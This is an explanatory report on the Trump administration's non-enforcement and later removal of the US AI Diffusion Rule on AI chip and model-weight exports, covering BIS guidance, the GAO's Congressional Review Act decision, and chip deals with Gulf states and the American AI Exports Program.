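# The Trump administration's rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 to December 2026

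## The AI Diffusion Rule and the objections to it, January to May 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation on exports of advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models. The Biden administration released it on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It expanded a licensing system that had applied mainly to China to cover the whole world, and it capped the computing power that most countries could buy. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it.

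### How chip export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods that also have military uses. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) give each controlled item a classification number and list the destinations for which an exporter needs a license, meaning BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS normally grants a license if the EAR set a "presumption of approval" and refuses it if they set a "presumption of denial." A license exception allows an exporter who meets stated conditions to ship without applying for a license.

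US controls also cover many chips that never enter the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, the EAR apply to goods that a foreign factory makes with US technology, software or equipment. The rule is important for AI chips because companies such as Nvidia design them in the United States and have them made in Taiwan.

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

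TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry usually counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under classification 3A090.a, the main category for advanced AI chips. So does a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its processing performance is high enough relative to its area.

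Take the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip of the period. Nvidia lists its speed at 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and BIS counts speed without it. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's page on the same chip, the values without sparsity are half as high. That leaves 1,979 trillion operations per second, which already includes the factor of 2. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. (The 16-bit speed is half as high again, so it gives the same answer.)

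BIS first required a license to send advanced chips to China in October 2022. It had concluded that Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to other countries of concern, and to sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Buyers in most other places still needed no license. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, described the earlier system as "a simple line drawn around China and a small handful of countries".

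### What the rule required

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS began requiring a license by default to send 3A090.a chips to any destination, with exceptions for transactions it considered low-risk. What a buyer could get depended on where it was located and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

Companies from 18 allies and partners kept nearly unrestricted access to the chips. Ten were European Union members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A buyer there had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies outside the group, or rent them to such companies to train the most advanced models. BIS left its strict rules for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries unchanged.

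All remaining countries formed a middle group. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) put their number at about 150. They included close US partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025). Buyers in the middle group could get chips in several ways.

The simplest was an exception for small orders. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license, counting purchases from all sellers. According to TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*, this was enough for most universities and for medical and research institutions. Silicon Republic's *US announces new export rule to curb misuse of AI chips* reported that these orders also did not count toward the national limits.

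For larger orders, an exporter could apply for a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to a country reached a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, and would refuse applications after that. BIS could raise a country's limit by up to 100 percent if its government gave the United States suitable security assurances. The rule included a list for such countries, but no country was on it when the rule was published.

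The largest quantities were open only to data center operators that BIS had vetted in advance, known as validated end users. There were two kinds:

- Universal status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. One approval would let a company build data centers anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, within limits on where it put its computing power. No more than 25 percent could be outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any single country there. A US company also had to keep at least half at home. So a US company that owned a million H100s could place up to 500,000 abroad, of which at most 250,000 could go to the middle group and 70,000 to any one country in it.
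- National status was open to companies from the middle group as well, and it covered one country at a time. Each operator had its own limit, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. Several operators could work in the same country, and their chips did not count toward the country limit.

Dividing these limits by the H100's TPP of 15,832 turns them into numbers of chips:

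| Limit | TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 |
| Country limit, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790,000,000 | 49,898 |
| National operator, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 39,982 |
| National operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,858 |

The results agree with the round numbers that officials used in public. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, notes that the White House equated the small-order limit with roughly 1,700 advanced chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the country limit at 50,000 chips. Because BIS set the limits in processing power, they would have allowed fewer chips as chips became more powerful. For a chip twice as powerful as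 the H100, the country limit would have been about 25,000 units.

Validated status required an operator to meet US government standards for securing sensitive data and have an outside assessor attest to this every year. The operator had to screen its staff for past work for the Chinese government or military, report its chips to BIS twice a year, and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how long a signal takes to reach nearby servers.

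The rule also controlled exports of AI models. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* called these the first such controls. They applied to model weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and a thief can quickly copy them and send them anywhere. BIS therefore required a license to export the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations, unless the developer had published them. It used this threshold as a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could store such weights in most of the world without a license if the facility was secure. Everyone else had to apply for a license, and BIS would presume denial. The control also covered weights that foreign developers produced abroad on chips subject to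 the EAR.

The control did not cover published model weights, because BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. BIS also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, on the grounds that no one would have reason to steal it. People abroad could still use even the most advanced models through apps and APIs.

BIS issued all this as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and the count toward the country limits began that day, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15, when the comment period also closed. Data center operators had until January 15, 2026 to meet the requirements on facility security, cybersecurity and staff vetting.

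### What the rule was for

BIS first justified a worldwide system by pointing to diversion, the movement of exported chips to a prohibited buyer, country or use. It cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed. A worldwide license requirement would let BIS see where chips went and who used them. Defense One (2025) likewise described the rule as a response to smuggling and loopholes in the 2022 and 2023 controls.

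BIS set the limits on location partly to prevent diversion and partly because it wanted the largest data centers, those able to train the most advanced models, to be in the United States and in countries where it saw little risk of theft or misuse. It set the limits for national operators about 12 months behind the computing power that it expected the most advanced models to need, so companies in the middle group could train good models but not the newest and most powerful ones.

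The administration also meant to use the supply of chips as leverage. Operators could obtain more chips by accepting US security conditions, and governments could do so by aligning their export controls with those of the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set "the export and security terms" for the AI market. This approach could work only if buyers wanted American chips enough to accept the terms, and much of the dispute was about whether they did.

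### The objections and the replies

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, immediately attacked the rule as a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". Brookings also objected to the complexity of the limits on middle-group countries. The White House responded to the charge of secrecy by saying it had spent ten months talking with industry, members of Congress from both parties and foreign partners, Silicon Republic reported. The administration did consult, but BIS used a legal exemption to issue the rule without first publishing a draft for comment. BIS estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions to its paperwork, but that number seems a poor measure of the burden because it leaves out the cost of bringing a data center up to the security standards.

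The weakest claim in Finkle's statement was that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. Some gaming chips are powerful enough to fall under 3A090, but BIS widened an existing license exception to let exporters ship chips not designed or marketed for data centers to any destination except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

Lost sales were a more serious objection. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule alongside Nvidia, which earned more abroad than in the United States. The rule did not change the controls on China, so the 17 percent of Nvidia's revenue that came from there was not at stake. Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power from data centers in many countries, so the ceilings of 25 and 7 percent affected them directly. Brookings predicted that the rule would reduce global demand for US-designed chips.

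The White House answered that 50,000 chips per country would still serve foreign governments, hospitals and local businesses. It could have added that a single national operator could have held more than six times the country limit by 2027. The 50,000 figure, which got most of the attention, therefore understated what a middle-group country might obtain. But the larger amounts depended on BIS's approval and an agreement between the two governments, and a company planning a data center could not count on getting either.

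The grouping of countries also strained alliances. Fortune reported that countries as well as companies had expressed displeasure. The favored list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, among others. BIS said that it had chosen places whose governments guard against diversion and whose companies would use AI to advance shared security interests, which implied that the others fell short. Supporters of the rule pointed out that countries could improve their position, above all by signing an arrangement that would double their limit. Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order* quoted Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, as saying that the policy took into account "the desire of our allies to share in the benefits of this technology".

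The most far-reaching objection was that the rule would help China. Brookings argued that limits on American chips would give other countries a reason to build computing systems without them, weakening US leadership in AI over time. Nvidia similarly argued that the rule would hurt American competitiveness. If they were right, Washington would lose some of its leverage each time it restricted access to American chips, because other countries would rely on them less.

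The evidence on the other side concerned supply. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a submission from the think tank IAPS, argued that US controls had already left Chinese companies short of computing power, and that leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba had acknowledged this. A country that cannot meet its own demand for AI chips probably has few to sell abroad. This is a good answer for the first year or two, but it is less convincing over a longer period, because chip production can grow and a buyer who has built a data center around one company's chips and software may be slow to switch.

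## The announcement of May 13, 2025, its guidance documents and its legal force

### What Commerce announced

BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), gave three reasons for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation," burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status." Critics had made much the same objections since January, and Commerce offered no figures or examples to support them.

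Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. He promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. BIS said a formal repeal would follow in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and that it would replace the rule at some later point. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS did not say when the replacement would come or what would be in it.

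Commerce published two versions of the press release, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, later compared in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce wrote that it "announced" a rescission in the webpage version and "initiated" one in the PDF. "Initiated" was the accurate word. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, for another 18 months. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) had reported that the rule was already rescinded.

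David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, soon gave another reason for repealing the rule. Fortune (2025) reported that a Malaysian deputy minister had described a national AI program that would run on Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei. Sacks shared reports of the speech, which seemed to show a country turning to China when it could not get enough American chips. The evidence was weak, because the deputy minister's office retracted the remarks and Huawei told Fortune that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

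BIS sought to compete with Huawei both by easing access to American chips and by warning companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law. It gave the warning in one of three guidance documents it published alongside the announcement.

### The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

The warning rests on General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on dealing in an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred or will occur in connection with it. The ban covers buying, selling, financing, transporting, storing, servicing and using the item. In BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the agency applied it to three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, in four steps:

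1. The chips are probably subject to the EAR, even if a factory in China makes them. Their designers probably used US software or technology, or the factory used equipment that derives from US technology. Either is enough under a foreign direct product rule.
2. Someone therefore probably needed a license to produce them. BIS pointed to two transfers in particular: the designer sends its design files to the factory, and the factory sends the finished chips back. A license may also have been necessary because some of the companies involved were on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions.
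3. Unless the companies had those licenses, they probably violated the EAR in making the chips.
4. Anyone who then buys or uses the chips, knowing this, may violate General Prohibition 10.

The last step depends on what a buyer knows. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and BIS wrote that there was a "high probability" that the chips had required a license. A company that had read the guidance would therefore find it hard to claim ignorance. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the guidance in effect "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry." The law firm Hughes Hubbard called the guidance the first warning of its kind based on a presumption of high probability.

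BIS addressed the guidance to people and companies in the United States and abroad, and listed imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges among the possible penalties. The three Ascend models were examples, and the same presumption applied to any chip powerful enough to be classified under 3A090 if its developer or producer, or that company's ultimate parent, was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

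A buyer could protect itself by confirming with its supplier that BIS had authorized the transfers of both the design files and the finished chips. That would be difficult, because the buyer would need cooperation from the companies BIS suspected. BIS also said it would not pursue anyone who obtained a chip solely to test its technical capabilities.

The argument is plausible, but each of its steps is only probable, and BIS did not identify a specific illegal shipment. BIS would also find it hard to enforce its position against a Chinese company using the chips at home. The threat was probably strongest for companies outside China that did business with the United States and needed access to American goods.

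Commerce worded its warning more strongly in the original press release than in the guidance itself. The Japan Times reported that Commerce first said using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. Commerce then changed the release to refer only to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates the updated release to May 16. But BIS kept the guidance, including the presumption against the three Ascend models, as Export Compliance Daily noted in *China Threatens 'Legal' Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance on Huawei* (2025).

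### China's response

The announcement came just after US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 10 and 11 to ease their trade dispute. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 2025) first responded publicly on May 15, when a spokesperson called the measure "unilateral coercion" and demanded that Washington correct it.

The change in wording did not satisfy Beijing. On May 19, the ministry said the substance of the restrictions was the same, according to the Chinese state media report *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (CGTN, 2025). It accused the United States of violating the consensus reached in Geneva and of interfering with how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China. The ministry was right about the substance, since BIS had softened its summary of the guidance but had not changed the legal theory.

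Two days later the ministry warned that anyone who implemented the US measures, or helped to, could be violating China's anti-foreign sanctions law. According to Export Compliance Daily, this law gives Beijing broad discretion to penalize companies for obeying foreign restrictions on China. A multinational company with Ascend chips in a Chinese data center could therefore risk US penalties if it kept using them and Chinese penalties if it stopped because of the guidance. The ministry also argued that the United States was depriving other countries of the right to develop their own chips and AI industries (Xinhua, *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"*, 2025).

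### Training AI models for Chinese companies

A Chinese company can train a model on advanced AI chips without importing them, by renting remote access to them in another country's data center. In its policy statement on AI training, BIS (2025) explained when existing rules might require a license for this.

The license requirement depends on two facts about the model. A company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country must be the one training it or having it trained, and the model must be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence. If a supplier knows both, it may need a license for any of three activities:

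- sending chips to a data center operator that will use them for the training;
- transferring chips that are already abroad, which under the EAR includes a change in who uses them or for what purpose;
- providing support or services for the training, if the supplier is a US person.

Suppose a data center operator in Malaysia rents Nvidia chips to a Chinese retailer, which trains a model to recommend products. Nothing in the policy statement suggests that the operator needs a license. If the operator learns that the customer is building the model for a military intelligence agency, the operator may need one before going ahead, even though the chips stay in the data center. An American engineer who knowingly helps with the project may also need a license.

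Most cases are less clear, because the same language model can write advertisements and analyze intercepted messages. A chip supplier may know that a Chinese company is training a powerful model without knowing who will use it. BIS said that access to advanced chips for training had "the potential to enable" military uses, but a supplier can know of that potential without knowing of an actual military use. BIS did warn companies not to "self-blind," or avoid facts that would show they need a license. The law firm Hughes Hubbard advised interpreting training "for or on behalf of" a Chinese company to include indirect arrangements.

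BIS also reserved the right to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs." The law firm Crowell & Moring compared this to a secondary sanction, a penalty the United States imposes on foreigners for dealings outside its jurisdiction. For a data center operator that depends on Nvidia, the threat could matter more than the license requirement, since a listing could cut off its supply of chips.

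Commerce's press release announced a warning about using American chips to train Chinese AI models and for inference (running the finished models), but the policy statement covers only training. BIS did not adopt a control on remote access itself until November 2026.

### The guidance on diversion

The last document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists 11 warning signs and seven recommended checks to help sellers avoid supplying smugglers.

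Several of the warning signs BIS gave sellers concern timing, such as a customer having bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began, or having sharply increased its purchases since then. These signs would also flag many honest buyers, because demand for AI chips grew rapidly everywhere after ChatGPT's release that November. Other signs are more specific to smuggling. A customer may have almost no online presence, refuse to say where its parent company is, or share an address with a company under US sanctions. A freight forwarder may be listed as the final recipient of a large order.

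BIS gave data centers particular attention. It advised sellers to be suspicious if a data center cannot confirm that it has the electricity, cooling and space to run the chips, since it may be planning to pass them on. The same applies if a company that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS recommended that sellers get a written statement from the data center that it has the necessary infrastructure and that the buyer may operate there, then verify the statement through a site visit or an independent auditor.

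Data centers of 10 megawatts or more deserved extra scrutiny because they could provide a lot of computing power for training. If each H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, 10 megawatts can power about 7,700 of them.

The seller does much of the work in these checks, and it loses a sale if it finds a problem. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the largest buyers abroad would have needed BIS's approval and an outside security assessment every year. The guidance was not binding in that way, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted, but companies could not safely ignore it. If a seller overlooked a published warning sign and its chips ended up in China, BIS could use that as evidence that the seller had known they would, or had chosen not to find out.

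### What exporters could rely on

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, repealing a rule counts as rulemaking, so Commerce could not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release. BIS had to issue another regulation to remove the text. It had issued the original rule without first publishing a draft and could presumably have repealed it the same way, so a long comment period does not explain why BIS left the text in place until November 2026.

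Until then, exporters had BIS's promise not to enforce the rule, and in practice most could return to the controls that applied before January 2025. But the promise did not give them a license. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. If a company shipped chips to Poland in June 2025 without a license that the AI Diffusion Rule required, the government could in principle bring a case until June 2030, during the next presidential term.

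General Prohibition 10 added to the risk, because a company that later bought, financed or serviced the chips could also be liable if it knew the original shipment was a violation. BIS had applied this reasoning to Ascend chips the same day it announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

The government would find a case of this kind difficult to win. The company would point to BIS's public statement, and Pillsbury thought exporters could arguably say they had relied on it. The risk was probably small for any one shipment, but harder to dismiss for a bank or cloud company committing billions of dollars to data centers abroad.

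Companies also lost the rule's benefits, such as its new license exceptions and advance approval for data center operators, because BIS was acting as though the rule no longer existed. Operators had little reason to plan projects around the approval program, since BIS intended to abolish it.

### The GAO decision

In a July 2025 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican member, asked the administration to reinstate some of the rule's provisions, although these were still legally in force. They argued that export controls discourage companies from moving critical technologies such as AI abroad.

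On November 19, 2025, Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was subject to the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. Congress then has a limited period to pass a resolution rejecting a rule. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that a special procedure allows the Senate to pass the resolution by a simple majority. The president can veto the resolution. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no effect and the agency cannot reissue it in substantially the same form.

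GAO answered on May 12, 2026, and treated the planned rescission and the non-enforcement policy as separate actions. It found that the rescission was not yet final, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, so Congress had nothing to review. But it found that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, because it applied to every company that the AI Diffusion Rule covered, governed future conduct, and changed official policy. Commerce should therefore have submitted the policy to Congress before it took effect.

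Commerce had argued that the whole announcement was preliminary. It relied on a test from *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 federal appeals court case, under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when someone can sue an agency, and that it does not determine what Congress may review. In any case, Kessler's order did not look preliminary. GAO contrasted it with draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had asked for comments and planned to revise the text, whereas Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule.

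Commerce also argued that it was only announcing how it would use its enforcement discretion. This argument was harder to assess. Agencies cannot pursue every violation. The Congressional Review Act also exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they do not substantially affect outsiders' rights or obligations. GAO applied that exemption in 2024 to the Education Department's 12-month suspension of penalties for missed student loan payments. Borrowers still owed the money, and interest continued to accrue.

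GAO said that BIS had gone further by setting aside a whole system of licenses, reporting duties and exceptions, with no plan to enforce it later. GAO found a closer parallel in its January 2026 decision on the National Credit Union Administration, which had used a press statement to end a requirement that some credit unions report their income from overdraft fees. GAO also quoted Commerce's claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties," which was hard to reconcile with the argument that the policy was an internal matter.

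GAO accepted that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, so exporters still had their legal obligations, much as the student borrowers did. This is in some tension with GAO's answer that those obligations "no longer function in practice." The answer seems right about how companies would behave, but it makes the boundary between setting enforcement priorities and suspending a rule partly a matter of degree.

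The decision made it riskier for exporters to rely on the announcement. Pillsbury concluded that the rule remained in effect "without a legally valid action to exempt compliance" and advised companies to keep checking transactions against it. But GAO cannot force an agency to submit a rule, and when Pillsbury wrote, BIS had neither submitted the policy nor said whether it would.

On May 18, 2026, Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Under Senate practice, this can start the period for fast-track disapproval even if the agency never submits the rule. In March she had used the same procedure against another BIS measure, introducing *S.J. Res. 112* (2026) to disapprove the agency's one-year suspension of restrictions on affiliates of companies on the Entity List. President Trump would likely have vetoed a resolution against the non-enforcement policy, which his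 administration had adopted.

In June, Warren and Andy Kim, another Democratic senator, blamed the administration's failure to update its regulations for a loophole that may have let Chinese companies obtain advanced American chips (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure to Close AI Chip Loophole*). In a July 23 letter to Kessler, she invoked a power under the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR, to require documents about chip-control enforcement (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). Congress did not overturn the non-enforcement policy before BIS formally removed most of the rule that November.

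## Export deals and the push to sell the American AI stack, May 2025 to 2026

### Agreements in place of country limits

Before Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, officials were discussing how to replace its country limits. Reuters reported in April 2025 that some wanted to negotiate with governments one at a time, which would let President Trump use access to American chips in trade talks. The administration then took much of this approach without issuing a general regulation. A government would promise security measures and investment in the United States, and Commerce would agree to license chips.

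The Persian Gulf was a natural place to start because buyers there still needed licenses. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS kept enforcing its older controls, which covered some countries that raised security concerns as well as those under an arms embargo. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were listed over missile technology concerns. After May 2025, a data center in Abu Dhabi still needed a license to buy American chips, while in practice one in Poland did not.

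In another such agreement, on November 23, 2026, Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). (SI stands for "Super Intelligence," the administration's new name for AI.) Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that US companies operate there. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, the total would be six times the old country limit.

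Commerce said that the deal had "rigorous security requirements," covering physical access, remote access and checks on customers, and that BIS would monitor compliance. It also presented the deal as trade policy, linking it to a $1.2 trillion economic partnership that Trump had agreed with Qatar in May 2025. In a February 2026 joint statement on a trade agreement, the United States and India also said they would increase trade in the processors used in data centers.

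Some large projects needed no such agreement. A week after the Qatar announcement, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Israel had been in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle group, but BIS was not enforcing the license requirement there.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

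Trump visited the Gulf the same week Commerce announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. During the trip, the UAE presented plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. The center of the project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is developing with Nvidia and other US companies, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

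Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and US companies building data centers in the UAE would get the rest. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in American data centers at least as large as those it was building at home and to align its national security regulations more closely with those of the United States.

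Saudi Arabia made its deals through Humain, an AI company the Saudi government launched that month. Nvidia said it would sell Humain several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 of its GB300 model.

The licenses came later and covered far fewer chips. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that Commerce had approved in September shipments to its UAE data centers. On November 19, during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, Commerce authorized G42 and Humain to receive up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. That was about 6 percent of the 600,000 Nvidia chips Humain had said earlier that day it planned to buy.

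G42 said it would run the chips under a compliance system that US officials had approved. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised to keep matching the company's projects at home with investment in the United States (AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*).

In July 2026 BIS went much further, dropping the license requirement for three groups of buyers in the UAE:

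- government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

BIS set no limit on the number of chips these buyers could receive, but it required the recipient and every end user to be on the approved list, so G42 could not simply resell its chips to an unlisted company. Restrictions on prohibited users and uses, such as weapons programs, still applied. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days.

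The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts first. BIS expects them to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, but it did not define that phrase, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. UAE officials have indicated that US investors would own most of G42, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. The deadline gives Washington some leverage over future purchases, but letting the approval expire would not recover chips that G42 had already installed.

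BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's commitment to protect US technology and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)). Military help is not evidence that an ally's data centers are secure, though it may be a good reason to reward the ally.

By late 2026, much of what the governments had promised was still unbuilt, including parts of the Abu Dhabi campus. In October, Humain and Nvidia announced plans to deploy about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting in the last quarter of 2026 and expanding to large scale from mid-2027. If those figures describe the same equipment, each chip needs about 3 kilowatts. At that rate, the 35,000 chips that Commerce authorized for G42 in 2025 would use about 110 megawatts, or roughly a ninth of Stargate UAE's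 planned capacity.

The war with Iran raised doubts about whether companies would keep building in the Middle East. Nvidia said in October that its plans there had not changed (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

### The AI Action Plan and the American AI Exports Program

On July 23, 2025, the White House set out a broader export policy in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan called for selling the whole American AI stack (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. The White House argued that if the United States failed to meet foreign demand, those countries would turn to its rivals.

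The plan also included measures against diversion. The White House told agencies to explore chip features that would let them verify a chip's location. It told Commerce to work with intelligence officials on enforcement and to check more often how buyers abroad use their chips. It also wanted new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, and it wanted allies to adopt matching controls. It was prepared to use foreign direct product rules and tariffs against countries that supplied what the United States withheld. Promoting exports is compatible with these controls but makes them harder to enforce, because BIS has to watch more data centers as exports grow.

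Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on the same day, giving Commerce 90 days to create a program promoting these exports. Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program on October 21 (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*) and began taking applications in April 2026. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said it would help ensure that global AI infrastructure "is built on American technology, standards, and values" (International Trade Administration).

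Groups of companies apply together as a consortium. The lead company must be American, have its main place of business in the United States and not be a subsidiary of a foreign company. Other members can be foreign, but not from China or another "country of concern." The conditions appear in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which requires every package to cover five layers:

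1. chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware and infrastructure;
2. systems for preparing and labeling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 percent of the value of its hardware layer comes from the United States. This could be difficult to meet because Commerce counts value from US-based manufacturing, and the industry's most valuable chips are made in Taiwan. But Commerce can approve a package that falls below 51 percent. It can also make exceptions for a foreign company that supplies most of the hardware or the AI model in its home country, which may help with governments that want a local company involved.

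US officials promote approved packages to foreign governments and businesses. A consortium may also get faster review of its export licenses and referrals to federal lenders. Commerce guarantees none of this. It can still refuse a license, a lender can decline financing, and a foreign buyer can choose another supplier.

Commerce received 78 applications by the June 30, 2026 deadline (International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026)). It had aimed to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, but did not name the first 33 approved consortia until November 16. Only 19 companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Commerce was due to start taking applications on November 30 for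 individual deals, which need not include all five layers (Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

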